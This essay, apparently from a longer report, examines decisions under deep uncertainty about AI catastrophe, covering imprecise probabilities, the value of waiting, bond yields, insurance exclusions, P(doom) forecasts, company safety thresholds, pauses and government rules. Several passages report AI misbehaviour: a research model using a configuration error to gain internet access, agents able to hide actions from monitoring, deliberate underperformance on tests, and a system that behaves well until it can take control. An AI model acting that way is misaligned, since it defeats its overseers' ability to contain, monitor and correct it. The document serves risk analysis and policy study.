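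### Does every choice reveal a probability?

A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with precise probabilities, can say that these rules are unnecessary, because anyone offered the bet must either take it or refuse it, and so must act as if p were above or below 0.44. Greaves allows that this sceptical view may be right, in which case each person should settle on a probability somehow and then follow expected value.

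But a single choice is consistent with every probability on one side of 0.44, and also with having no probability and picking at random. Several choices together reveal more, but Ellsberg's bets show that there may be no single probability that fits them all. Having to choose also doesn't give someone a reason to prefer one option. Someone escaping a fire may run for one of two unmarked doors without thinking it is more likely to be the exit.

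A small bonus for acting helps separate ignorance from indifference. If a person thought that acting and doing nothing were exactly equal in value, one extra unit for acting would decide the matter. If the person instead has a range of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6, the bonus moves the expected value of acting to between −25 and +29, which leaves them as undecided as before.

The Bayesian has a stronger argument: people without precise probabilities can make exchanges that are certain to lose money. Suppose someone holds the bet with the one-unit bonus. They exchange it for doing nothing, which is better if p is 0.3, and then exchange that for the bet without the bonus, which is better if p is 0.6. Some probability in the range favours each exchange, but together they lose one unit whatever happens. DiGiovanni answers that this argument assumes people must judge each choice without regard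 to earlier ones. A person who remembers giving up the bonus can refuse the second exchange.

The worst-case rule has a similar problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga raised in 2010 with bets of this kind. A cautious person refuses the first bet because its worst expected value is −26. They are then offered a second bet, which gains 100 if the event doesn't happen and loses 80 if it does. Its worst expected value is −8, so they refuse that too. Yet the two bets together gain 20 whether or not the event happens. A person who knows both offers are coming can plan to accept both. If the second offer is a surprise, they miss a sure gain they couldn't have foreseen when they refused the first.

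These examples are good reasons to plan related choices together, but they don't help anyone find the right probability. Someone who is certain that p is 0.3 and someone who is certain that it is 0.6 are both immune to such losses, yet they make opposite choices about the original bet.

### When is it better to wait?

Sometimes a third option makes the disagreement about p irrelevant. Suppose that waiting a year costs 10 and reveals whether the event will happen. The person then acts only if it will, for an expected value of 100p − 10. This ranges from 20 to 50 and exceeds the value of acting now or doing nothing at every probability in the range. Waiting remains the best option as long as it costs less than 30. A test that is right only three times in four would still be worth up to 8.5.

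Keeping options open is attractive under deep uncertainty mainly because people who can't agree on a probability can still agree that it is worth finding out more. The argument requires that the information will arrive, that it will bear on the choice, and that the choice will still be available. DiGiovanni mentions that some altruists might be able to justify saving money until the situation is clearer. But a saver has to guess when that will be and whether the money will still be useful by then.

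Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a measure of openness that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed in 1972. It is the share of acceptable long-run plans that are still possible after a first decision. If a government has 20 acceptable plans for advanced AI and a licensing law would leave 15 of them possible, the law scores 0.75. The measure doesn't need a probability for each plan, but it treats all plans as equally important, so dividing one plan into ten variants can change the score.

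Waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose that acting now would prevent a disaster that costs 1,000 and has a probability h of striking during the year. Ignoring other costs, waiting is better than acting now by

80(1 − p) − 1,000h.

For every p between 0.3 and 0.6, waiting is better if h is below 3.2%, and acting now is better if h is above 5.6%. If nobody can narrow h to less than the range from 1% to 10%, the advantage of waiting ranges from −68 to +46, and the person is again clueless about which option is better.

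Governments and developers might have to decide whether to pause AI development without a defensible probability of disaster. A pause would give researchers time to learn whether advanced systems keep to their designers' aims. Development can usually resume after a pause, whereas it may be impossible to withdraw a system that has gone wrong. But during a pause, people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure, and a less careful developer might carry on. The case for a pause is therefore stronger if the main developers all stop and use the time for research.

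A small trial can avoid some of the losses from waiting. In the example, a trial at a tenth of the full size loses at most 8, and if it succeeds, the person can go on to gain the full 100. Its expected value ranges from about 24 to 57, and at every p it is again better than acting at full scale or doing nothing. This works only if the damage from a failed trial stays small, which is easier to guarantee for a new flood wall than for an AI system that can copy itself.

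## What do investors, insurers, AI companies and governments do in practice?

Bond traders and insurers set prices every day, so they can't wait for a defensible probability of an AI disaster. Companies training the next model can delay, but they lose something by waiting. All of them have found ways to act without a good estimate, and each way leaves somebody exposed to the risk.

### Why a bet on catastrophe can't pay out

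Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* points out that someone who bets on AI killing everyone can't collect, because the other party won't be alive to pay. The economist Tyler Cowen still wants alarmists to trade on their views. He argues that if they are right, fear should move markets before the disaster happens.

Markets do price some milder harms. The share price of CrowdStrike, a security firm, has more than doubled in six months, to nearly 200 times its forecast yearly earnings, partly because of worries about AI-enabled hacking. An investor willing to take more risk who thinks regional banks are easy targets for hackers could buy credit-default swaps, which pay out if those banks fail to repay their debts.

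A bet on extinction can work if the sceptic pays first. Suppose a sceptic gives a pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist promises to pay back a larger sum in ten years if anyone is alive. A pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could promise up to $200 and expect to break even. Those terms amount to a loan at about 7% a year, so beliefs about extinction should affect interest rates.

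### What interest rates imply about AI

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the prospect of either explosive growth or extinction should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow now to spend some of that wealth early. People who expect to die see little point in saving. In both cases, lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer higher rates.

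A standard approximation for the yearly real rate is

r = ρ + γg + h,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, h is the yearly risk of extinction and γ is the risk-aversion parameter from Jones's models. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 20%, it would be 21%.

In the forum post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or investors badly underestimate how soon it will come. Anyone who believes investors are wrong could borrow at today's rates or bet against long-term bonds. If the real yield on a 30-year bond with a single final payment rose from 3% to 6%, its price would fall by 58%. Unlike a bet on extinction, a bet against bonds pays while there is still time to spend the money,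 if other investors change their minds early enough.

Low rates are much weaker evidence against a modest chance of such futures than the formula suggests. A bond's price reflects the average worth of its final payment across all possible futures. The payment is worth nothing if everyone is dead, and almost nothing if everyone is extremely rich. So a probability q of such a future lowers the price by at most a fraction q. The table shows the resulting real yield for a bond that would otherwise yield 2%.

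| Chance that the payment will be worthless | Ten-year bond | Thirty-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 28% | 10% |

This calculation works even if consumption is infinite, because an extra dollar is then worth nothing. Destitution is a problem for it, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem, and a chance of destitution would lower interest rates. A chance of ordinary economic stagnation would also lower rates, and could offset the rise caused by a chance of explosive growth.

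Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth can take different forms. The argument that AI will raise interest rates works best if growth means more of what people already buy. If AI instead brought something new and expensive, such as a treatment that added thirty healthy years, people might save more to afford it.

*US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, gives the real yield on ten-year US government bonds as 2.89% on 19 November 2026. If the yield would have been 1.5% without AI, the table's method gives about a 13% chance that the payment will be worthless. It can't give more than 25% unless the yield would otherwise have been negative. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI will probably transform or end the world within a few years, but they are compatible with a one-in-ten chance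 of it.

But there are more ordinary explanations for interest rates. In early November, AI shares fell sharply while long-term yields barely moved. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) takes this as evidence that government deficits, rather than borrowing by AI companies, had pushed yields up. Yields fell during an earlier sell-off in October. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributes that fall to panicked investors buying safe assets, and the later rise to fears that the US central bank would raise rates to fight inflation. Neither explanation depends on anyone expecting explosive growth or extinction, so estimating the probability of either from yields is close to guesswork.

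Pricing a bond this way is expected-value reasoning that counts only futures in which somebody can pay and somebody can use the money. It doesn't require an estimate of how bad extinction would be, but it also gives investors no reward for preventing extinction. People without savings can't hedge against even the milder harms.

### Insurers leave AI out

Insurers usually pool many similar risks and charge for the average loss, but they have increasingly declined to cover losses from AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Carrier Management (2026) describes one that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. In July a lawyer reported there that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators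 for permission to use the new wording.

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for tools to handle this emerging risk. Until then, many policies had not mentioned AI, which the law firm Fenwick notes left their coverage unclear. Hindustan Times gives a more basic reason, based on Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty: the threats are so new and the evidence so thin that neither buyers nor sellers know what cover should cost.

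Suppose a claim would cost $10 million and its yearly probability could be anything from 0.1% to 5%. The expected yearly cost is between $10,000 and $500,000. An insurer that charges $500,000 will find few customers, but it may go bankrupt if it charges $10,000. Selling thousands of policies helps only if the claims are fairly independent. If most customers use the same few AI models, one fault could hit many of them at once.

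Insurers that exclude AI from their policies are following the worst-case rule, giving up a possible profit to avoid a possible ruinous loss. That is sensible for the insurer, but it leaves businesses that use AI with more of the risk. Someone injured by a business's AI system may win in court and find that the business can't pay. Startups have begun to offer AI cover, but they are tiny compared with the possible losses.

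Fenwick compares the change to the early years of insurance against cyberattacks. That precedent is encouraging for common, moderate harms, because insurers could learn from thousands of separate attacks, but it doesn't help with a disaster that happens only once.

### Putting a number on doom

AI researchers often state a personal probability of catastrophe, known as P(doom). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

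The columnist Tim Harford, who reports both figures, doubts that exchanging them does much good. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting more rigorous by asking for a measurable outcome and a deadline, then checking what happened, but nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction that came true. Harford adds that even an accurate number may not help with a decision. A large maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't seriously ask what kind of machine would supply it, so even a perfect forecast would not have shown that laptops were coming.

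A common way to make P(doom) less arbitrary is to build it from estimates for separate stages. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that people would lose any plausible chance of stopping a hostile AI within ten years of the arrival of AI that can do most office work. It calls this figure a hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the other figures. Separating the stages makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about any stage.

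Harford is right that the numbers can be a substitute for thought, but a decision can still depend on the size of a risk when people refuse to put a number on it. In Jones's model of running a dangerous AI, starting was justified at a yearly risk of 1% but not at 2%.

### Forecasting smaller disasters

Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes. The smallest are losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and the largest is the death of a tenth of the world's population. Forecasts of the smaller disasters are useful because people can observe whether they happen. Harford reports forecasts of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050 for AI killing about a billion people. The forecast for a catastrophe from any cause is 8.5% by 2050.

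Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among AI experts, 70% among forecasters with strong records and 35% among the public. The experts and forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. For the experts, that implies roughly a 16% chance of one by then.

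The survey also asked about AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts' median answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

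METR's findings since then make the bottom row more relevant, at least for computer-based work. (The survey's rapid scenario also includes physical tasks.)

A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would cause about 800 million deaths, 800,000 times as many as one that killed a thousand people. If each tenfold rise in deaths made a disaster half as likely, the larger disaster would be about 60 times rarer than the smaller one, but if each tenfold rise made it ten times less likely, the larger one would be 800,000 times rarer. A few years of observing small disasters couldn't settle which pattern holds for disasters that large. Nordhaus's data on falls in national output had the same limitation.

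Some catastrophes might also happen without smaller accidents first. An AI system that behaved well until it could take control with little risk of being stopped would leave a clean record, so small accidents are weaker evidence about this kind of system than about careless ones.

An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI over the next century. Learning the answer to one of the best near-term questions they found would have narrowed the 20-point gap between the two sides by only about one point. Forecasting observable events won't settle P(doom) soon, but it is still worth doing because governments need to prepare for such events anyway.

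People who act on P(doom) are using the third rule for the bet in the previous section, which is to rely on the single best guess. If that guess is too low, it leaves everyone exposed, and there may be no chance to correct it. In thezvi, Mowshowitz recommends something closer to robust satisficing. He considers a plan bad if it needs superintelligence to arrive after 2027 or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027. He has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well.

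### Thresholds instead of expected harm

The leading AI companies mostly decide on precautions by testing what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a procedure with three main parts.

1. OpenAI chooses which abilities to track. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. The tracked areas are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
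2. It tests whether a model reaches one of two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes.
3. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and building working attacks on them, with no human help. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the rules call for OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company has specified good enough safeguards.

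None of these steps requires anyone to multiply a probability by a loss. That is an advantage, because a company can test whether a model breaks into a computer, but not how many people the model will eventually harm. However, someone still has to make a vaguer estimate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which means judging what is sufficient. A group of OpenAI's leaders makes recommendations, top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

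A safety case makes that judgement explicit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains how the argument has to change as AI improves. A developer can argue that a weak model isn't able to cause a catastrophe, but once a model is able to, the developer must argue that safeguards would stop it or that it would not use its abilities that way.

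The last argument is by far the hardest, because it relies on predicting the behaviour of a system that may be more capable than its testers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now uses safety cases but calls them an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of ability brings new complexity.

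Anthropic's first policy also relied on thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if a model was about to reach a new level before adequate protections were ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk from its deployed models. These reports bring back the estimates that thresholds had let companies avoid. Outsiders can now dispute a stated figure, although it may be no easier to defend than P(doom).

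Thresholds are a form of satisficing, in which a company proceeds once its protections are good enough. This method doesn't account for how many people use a model. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a Critical-level model at half the price of its predecessor, with the protections it had built for its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra. If each user adds the same small risk, ten times as many users add about ten times the expected harm, but the model stays at the same level. The method also gives little protection against dangers that nobody can yet measure. Deliberate underperformance on tests would make the other tests misleading, and OpenAI's 2025 list put it among the areas for further research.

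### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the first pause, which followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller ones, much like the small trial in the previous section. The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

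These measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut training off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training.

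OpenAI could decide to pause because it had just seen its containment fail, without knowing the probability that the next escape would cause a disaster. The pause let it find out in less than two weeks whether its containment worked, but the answer was incomplete. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

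A pause by one company also doesn't restrain the others. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November, describes the September pause as a real competitive disadvantage and calls for shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Taken literally, this means no benefit could justify even a tiny chance of losing control, which is the difficulty Nordhaus raised with the asteroid example. OpenAI's practice is less absolute. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at each stage, several layers of protection in case one fails, and holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it meets the company's standards.

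### Scenarios and precaution in government

In October 2023, before an international summit on AI safety, the UK's Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. The report describes five scenarios for 2030 and gives none of them a probability. In one, highly capable AI systems are widely available and behave unpredictably, while in another, AI falls short of expectations. Officials can test policies against all five scenarios and look for one that works tolerably well in each, much as RAND's analysts did with their simulated futures.

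Five scenarios are few enough for people to discuss each one properly, but the exercise doesn't prepare anyone for a scenario outside the five. A government also can't use the scenarios alone to divide a limited budget. If one policy helps most when AI disappoints and another when AI is dangerous, someone has to judge which future deserves more weight.

Laws need a rule that applies to particular companies. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk, even if nobody has forecast how likely harm is. Regulators can check the amount of computing far more easily than the chance of harm, but a smaller, more efficient model could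 be just as dangerous and fall below the threshold.

Governments can also restrict particular models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, both already released. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey that had closed two days earlier, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

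Some official rules depend on a probability. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally make protective measures mandatory. A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 5% over five years, which is below that threshold. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not within a year would put the risk far above it. A government would therefore have to decide whose estimate to use before applying such a rule to advanced AI.
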